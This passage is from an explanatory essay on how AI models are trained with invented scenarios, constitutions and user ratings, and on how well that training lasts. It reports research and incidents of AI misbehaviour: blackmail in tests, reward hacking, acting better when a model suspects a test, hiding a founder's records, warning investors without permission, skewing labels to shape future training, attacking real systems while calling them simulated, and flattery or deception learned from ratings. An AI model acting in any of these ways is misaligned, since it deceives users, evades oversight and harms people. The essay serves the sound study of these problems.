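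Each conversation looked reasonable alone, but the collection had too few questions that needed no clarification. A set of invented patients in which half have appendicitis has the same flaw. The team found that mixing in ordinary conversations helped, and built a program to look for patterns that occur too often in a dataset.

### Do values have outcomes?

One defense of inventing these dilemmas is that values have no outcomes to learn from, which is true of ultimate aims. A pathologist can find that an appendix was normal, but there is no such test for whether a model should have let Kyle wipe it. Records can show what follows from blackmail, but someone has to decide which results are bad and whether blackmail would be wrong even if the results were good. Outcome labels in medicine also depend on such decisions. For example, researchers chose to reward the AI Clinician only for survival.

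Most dilemmas, however, also contain questions about what an action will cause. Kutasov and colleagues published a randomly chosen example from their advice data, in which a security engineer at an electricity company asks about a rule that a person must approve any cyberattack defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. The company has this rule because an automated defence once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the engineer asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, saying that managers, operations staff and perhaps regulators should decide. It suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

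Whether people should keep control of such decisions is largely a question of values, but the right answer can also depend on how often the automated defences fail, which is a question of fact. Suppose that with the 10% limit, attackers succeed six times a year and cut off 20,000 customers each time, or 120,000 in total. With a 25% limit they succeed only twice, cutting off 40,000 in total, but each mistake by the automated defences cuts off another 47,000. The higher limit is then better if the defences make one mistake a year (87,000 customers cut off) and worse if they make two (134,000). Two engineers with the same values would give opposite advice if one expected one mistake a year and the other expected two.

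The company could estimate the number from its logs or from a trial on part of the network, but not from a constitution. Yet Claude's answer includes several factual claims, such as that agreeing on responses in advance could speed up approval, and that rushed reactions to attacks in the news can create new weaknesses. Both are plausible, but in the process that Kutasov and colleagues describe, Claude revises the answers to fit the constitution, and no step compares them with what happened to real power networks. Thousands of such answers could teach a model good priorities along with mistaken beliefs about how to achieve them. Cardiologists had both when they prescribed flecainide, an unsafe drug, to keep their patients alive.

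Some of the principles rest on predictions. In their document, Li and colleagues argue that a model should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, partly because it has too little information about its situation. Researchers could test this by having models predict the results of drastic actions in past cases where the results are known. Poor predictions would strengthen the argument for restraint, while accurate ones would mean the argument had to rest more on other grounds, such as people's right to make their own decisions.

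Experience can also change what people value. A patient who had chemotherapy to live six weeks longer may decide that the extra time was not worth the nausea. That judgement is useful evidence for anyone writing principles about medical advice, but another patient may disagree. Jagadeesh and colleagues leave the choice of values to public deliberation. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them.

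Developers can keep using invented dilemmas despite these two problems. They could base some on recorded incidents, such as attacks on power networks, and have engineers check the claims about causes against what happened. The model would then use the constitution to guide how it weighs the results, while keeping its claims about them consistent with the records.

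## Whether training on invented scenarios lasts into later training and real use

Developers rarely end a model's training with invented dilemmas. They often continue with reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, and people then use the model in situations that nobody wrote in advance. Three studies from 2026 tested whether what models learn from invented text lasts through further training. There is less evidence about real use, and some of it comes from accidents.

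### Documents about good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues had found that small models chose better answers to written questions after training on invented documents about well-behaved AIs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which AIs behave well, a second on as many in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

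On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On five of seven tests of behaviour in chats, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the version trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same. The good-AI version did better on a blackmail test, and the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the average scores of the three versions did not clearly differ.

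Both versions trained on the documents, including the one whose documents showed AIs behaving badly, did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without them. The researchers suggest that training on text about alignment made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in the text behaved. Without the version trained on bad examples, they could easily have credited the improvement to the good examples alone.

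This negative result covers only one method and one amount of training data. The 340 million tokens of documents were about a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues had used, and training on documents that explain a constitution may have more lasting effects than training on stories about AIs in general.

### When later training rewards cheating

Later training can also teach the opposite of what the invented cases taught. For example, a model may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Models that learn this can become worse in unrelated ways, such as helping people who want to cause harm. One known remedy is to tell the model during this training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour spreads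 much less to other situations.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether invented documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then rewarded the model for passing faulty tests on 103 programming problems, where it could pass only by cheating.

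Before the second stage, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. On a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, all four runs would have the highest scores by chance only once in 126 times. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the cheating from spreading to other misbehavior.

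The researchers also wrote documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right. The original model made no such link. After being trained on these documents and learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist answers much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the one between cheating and being bad.

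If so, the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues was an easy case, because models probably have no strong prior views on what a taste for cream cheese implies. Anthropic's stories about good AIs are a harder case if, as the company suspects, models have learned from science fiction how AIs behave under threat. Anthropic can also use far more text than this study did. Jose and Stastny tested one model on one set of tasks, and trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole model.

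### Rewarding a model for breaking its constitution

The third study started with a fuller version of the training that companies use. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two rules made it easy to measure whether the model had learned the constitution. The training used invented documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the rules.

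They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. In the original gpt-oss-20b, 60 steps of this training raised the rate of harmful answers to such requests from 8% to 82%. The models with a constitution reached 60% after the same number of steps, and by the end of training, at 120 steps, they were about as harmful as the original. When these models were also rewarded for following the constitution on other requests, the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm became harmful about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

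In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The models trained on the constitution learned to cheat on those tasks, but on short writing tasks, which were unlike the programming tasks, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The training on harmful requests also barely increased lying in these models, while lying rose in the original model. Much of what the models had learned from the constitution therefore lasted where the new rewards did not directly contradict it.

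The constitution also changed how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. The models apparently retained the rules but had learned to interpret them more narrowly.

Explaining the rules made little difference, although Li and colleagues had found that it helped, possibly because the reasons were poor. The constitution that gave reasons derived everything from American interests. It justified even the rule against harm by the need for the world to trust American AI. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, and they rewarded misbehaviour much more directly than a company would.

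Khursheed and colleagues cite two more encouraging studies. In Kutasov and colleagues' study, the effect of document training lasted through later training to be harmless. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, models resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparable model did. These results are compatible with the new ones, because training to be harmless doesn't reward the opposite behaviour, and a model that resists harmful fine-tuning for longer may still give way eventually. The most plausible reading is that lessons from invented cases can last if later training doesn't reward the opposite behaviour, but that a developer can't rely on them to make up for badly designed rewards.

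### When a model notices that a case is invented

Even if what a model learns from invented cases lasts through later training, the model may apply it only to cases that look invented. Evaluation awareness can therefore be a kind of distribution shift. A program that diagnoses appendicitis does not behave differently because a patient is hypothetical, but a language model may detect that an email about an affair and a planned shutdown looks like a test. If it has learned to behave well in such cases, its score may not predict how it behaves in real ones. Researchers who study doctors can avoid this problem by sending unannounced actors posing as patients, but it is much harder to stage a convincing opportunity for a model to commit blackmail.

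In 2025, Anthropic ran its blackmail scenario 500 times with Claude Opus 4, telling the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and asking it to consider which before acting.

| What the model said about its situation | Runs | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| It was real | 107 (21.4%) | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 6.5% |
| No stated view | 69 (13.8%) | Not reported |

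The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case tests understate how often it would misbehave in real use. Alternatively, the scenario may be so artificial that neither rate is a good guide to real use, since the model usually called it a test when asked. Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation but cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour.

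The comparison may also be confounded, because nobody assigned the runs to "real" and "evaluation" at random. In runs where the model was already inclined to refuse, it might also have looked for signs of a trick. It is better to compare runs with and without the question, because the researchers controlled whether it was included. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% or 96% of runs without the question, depending on the version of the scenario, and in at most 30% of runs with it, even if every run without a stated view ended in blackmail. Raising the possibility of a test therefore seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. That supports the first reading, as does the later finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

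Newer models can easily tell most tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. They also counted how often its reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that someone might be testing its alignment.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
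|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for secret rule-breaking | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability | 100% | 0% |

The first column mostly reflects obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The second is closer to what matters, because a model that could recognise a test may not think about whether it is in one. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the figures in the second column could be too low.

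Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In 11 of 20 runs of a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it objected to (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show a difference in either direction.

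A model's beliefs about its reward may matter as much as whether it believes it is being tested. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an OpenAI model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. Early in the model's reinforcement learning, the two copies were about equally honest in tests. Late in it, their honesty depended strongly on what they had been taught about the grader. These versions had received no safety training, so released models may be less sensitive to such beliefs. But a model that is honest because it expects a reward for honesty could pass a test and still be dishonest when it believes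 nobody is grading it.

### Behaviour in realistic and real settings

Lynch and colleagues built more realistic simulations than the blackmail test, with files, messages and a series of ordinary requests. In one, the founder of a failing company asks an AI agent to help close it down, and the files show an unexplained payment of $35,000 to the founder. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 instead overstepped by warning investors from the founder's laptop without permission.

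The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them on particular models, so these figures show that the failures can recur, but they don't measure how common the failures are in real use or rank the models fairly.

In another experiment, they asked Claude models to label whether another AI had obeyed its operator in transcripts where it had refused for ethical reasons. When told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the stated use was reversed. A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the errors. Developers who use a model to label training cases therefore have to check whether its labels describe the cases accurately or are skewed to influence what future models learn.

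Coercion fairly close to that in the blackmail test has also occurred without being staged. Lynch and colleagues mention a volunteer who rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model sent the police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited "destructive" submissions but did not rule out filling in forms. Other Claude models filed visa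 forms during tests, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on invented honeypots, but these trained it for a different kind of situation from the one that led to the false tip. Nobody had threatened the model or offered it anything, and it seems to have treated a real form as an exercise. The false tip therefore doesn't show that the honeypot training wore off.

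Four more serious incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises. Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic first thought the models had believed that everything was simulated. After a closer study, it concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

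In the exercises, models justified doing harm by calling the situation a simulation. This reverses the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that models behave better when they suspect a test, as happened in the blackmail test. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's suspicion always makes test results too optimistic.

### What incident records can add to training

Real incidents include situations that nobody thought to invent. Anthropic admits that its tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such cases.

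Developers can also rerun an incident, which doctors can't do with a patient. One of the models in the security exercises stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. That outcome would count as good behaviour, but when researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. They could also change one detail at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Reruns like these could provide better labels than the single original outcome.

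Incident records are a poor sample of real behaviour, though. The four incidents came from seven runs, and Anthropic found no others as severe when it scanned about 481 million transcripts. Incidents can also take months to find. One from January 2026 came to light only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. Anthropic found the false tip of 18 July in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

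People also mostly find the incidents they look for or receive complaints about. A network break-in leaves a victim and a trail of traffic, but bad advice about a medicine may leave neither. Training a model mostly on known incidents would therefore give it too many examples of break-ins and too few of ordinary mistakes.

Cases rebuilt from incidents can also lose their realism. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but the simulation cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

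### Checking a new model on real conversations

OpenAI avoids some of these problems by replaying real conversations. It removes identifying details, keeps everything up to a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use.

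The team compared its forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was more accurate than a no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, mostly because the replay did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

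Replaying is also weak where honeypots are most useful. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Ordinary chats rarely give a model the opportunity to do serious harm. The labels are still another model's judgements of the replies, so they do not show whether anyone followed bad advice or was harmed by it.

A compromise is to pick out the real conversations most likely to cause trouble. One of the chat tests in OpenAI's midtraining study used ChatGPT conversations in which models often deceived the user. Even on this more realistic test, the models trained on text about good AIs scored about the same as those trained on text about bad AIs. OpenAI also uses models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and finds that these are about twice as likely to contain violations of its model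 spec. It uses the change in mood to choose conversations to examine, and does not train models to improve users' moods.

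## GPT-4o and training on users' reactions

OpenAI had good reason not to train models to improve users' moods. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

User ratings are the closest thing to outcome data that chatbot developers have in large quantities. They are free and come from real people with real problems. But a rating records how the user felt about an answer at the time, not whether acting on it helped, so it is only a proxy for the outcome, as the cost of care was a proxy for illness.

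### How the update got through

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

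The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

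OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. If so, the experts had identified the fault before release.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured users' approval. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well on the test.

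OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and one got the chatbot to agree that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that version was sycophantic too, but OpenAI wanted to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

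*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but the update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

### A better rating and a worse result

In this invented example, 100 people ask a chatbot about a mole that has changed shape, and five of them have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The chatbot could either tell them that most such moles are harmless and suggest watching it, or tell them to see a doctor this week. People with melanoma are as likely as the others to follow the advice.

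| | Reassuring answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up that evening, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| People who soon see a doctor, out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Melanomas found early, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Melanomas found late, out of 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the main reward signal scores the cautious answer 0.8 and the reassuring one 0.7, while the ratings score them 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the cautious answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.71. If they make up half, the reassuring answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. The two answers tie when ratings make up one third. A signal that is harmless at a low weight can therefore change what a model learns when developers raise its weight or weaken the other signals.

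Asking for ratings later would not necessarily help. Suppose that a year later, the four people whose melanoma was found late after the reassuring answer all give it a thumbs-down, and the four whose melanoma was found early after the cautious answer all give it a thumbs-up. If nobody else changes their rating, the reassuring answer still gets more thumbs-ups, at least 76 compared with at most 64. Most people it reassured were fine, so they have no reason to give it a thumbs-down. To get the right result, the developers would have to count late melanomas, or give them far more weight than a thumbs-down.

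### What models learn from approval

Meta ran a cleaner experiment on its chatbot, which lets users add a heart, or Love reaction, to a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict which messages would get a Love reaction and used its predictions as a reward. They trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight of this reward, then randomly assigned users to them.

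| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after the user had said hello. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which could cause them to miss an important symptom in a medical conversation. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

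Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. But people who enjoy a chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back, whether or not its advice is good.

Training on approval can also teach a model to deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. One model, whose booking tool kept failing, learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model instead learned to talk people out of their trips. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated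 users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits while treating everyone else properly, and standard tests for sycophancy did not detect this. The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from bad feedback but doesn't measure how often real users give it.

Real people do reward flattery, though. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The flattering version left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than the non-flattering version did. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The researchers could not know who was right in each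 conflict, so some of these people may have deserved the reassurance. The study also measured only what people intended to do and did not track whether they apologised.

Ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude show a similar pattern. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or in which Claude made personal decisions for them, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it. But it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory, for example, doesn't know that anything went wrong,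 so they can't mark the conversation down for it.

Companies usually train on a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented prompts, it did not encourage or discourage risky answers much. That is better than the raw ratings, but it would not have corrected a model that already gave such answers.

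### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed letting the rater see the consequences first. They call the method hindsight simulation, and their main test was a shopping chatbot. A shopper needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the chatbot, which has a table of their features. The training works as follows:

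1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulator reveals whether the product has the feature.
4. A rater compares two such interactions, and training favours the kind of answer the rater preferred.

Ordinary training on ratings leaves out the third step, so the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out. That guess depends on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can get a better rating by raising false hopes. With the third step, the rating depends much more on the product itself, which the chatbot can't change by describing it differently.

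Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the shopper separately. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8. Under ordinary training, ratings rose while the benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under training with hindsight, both the ratings and the benefit rose.

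A language model simulated both the shopper and the rater during training. The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots, with half using each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
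| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have measured the first row, which shows almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Hindsight simulation, like the use of invented cases, avoids the wait for real consequences and the harm they might do, but a person or a program has to invent the consequences. This weakness doesn't show in the shop example because a table gives the correct answer. A simulator built in 1988 from cardiologists' knowledge would probably have shown flecainide suppressing a patient's extra heartbeats and the patient living longer, and raters would have approved.

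Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's words cannot influence those mistakes. This removes the reward for misleading the rater. But if the simulator overrates a treatment, training will still favour advice that leads people to choose it. The method therefore seems best suited to decisions whose results are easy to predict once the facts are known, such as choosing a product that meets a requirement.

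### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure ChatGPT's long-term usefulness. OpenAI still counted how many users came back each day, week and month, reasoning that people return to something useful.

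Return visits come later than ratings, but they are also a proxy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic update than to the other versions in the A/B test. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use it more.

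*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives better evidence, from an experiment comparing chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood more during a conversation, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this effect faded over the month, and the chatbots did not improve people's psychological or social health.

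GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It flattered users less, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still has a commercial reason to prefer models that people like, whatever it does with ratings in training.

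Developers could get better outcome data from the tests they already run. An A/B test is a randomised trial, so it avoids confounding, but the GPT-4o test lacked a good measure of whether the advice had helped. A company could ask users in both groups some weeks later what they did and how it turned out. Many would have something to report. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. The survey would miss rare harms and people who don't reply, and it would delay each update. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

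### Situations nobody thought to write down

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*). But a developer who ignored users' reactions would depend on experts to imagine what people will ask, and experts can't imagine everything. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the episode was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been much less common a year earlier and that OpenAI had not prioritized.

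Sharma and colleagues found people who had Claude write every message of a courtship, along with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. An expert writing test cases about relationships could easily have covered jealousy and divorce without thinking of this use.

Users also know things about their own needs that experts do not. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow a company's guidelines, while users have their own goals. A user who asked for a short answer and got a long one can judge that failure better than a physician with a list of criteria. User ratings are probably most reliable for faults like this, which users can see immediately.

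Developers can use reactions to find cases without treating them as the standard for a good answer. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. An expert can then work out what. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had more than 90 physicians help write rubrics for judging long, complex conversations. The situations can then come from real use, while the standard for a good answer comes from people the model isn't flattering. Developers also need to examine conversations that users liked, because a user whom the model has misled may well give it a thumbs-up.
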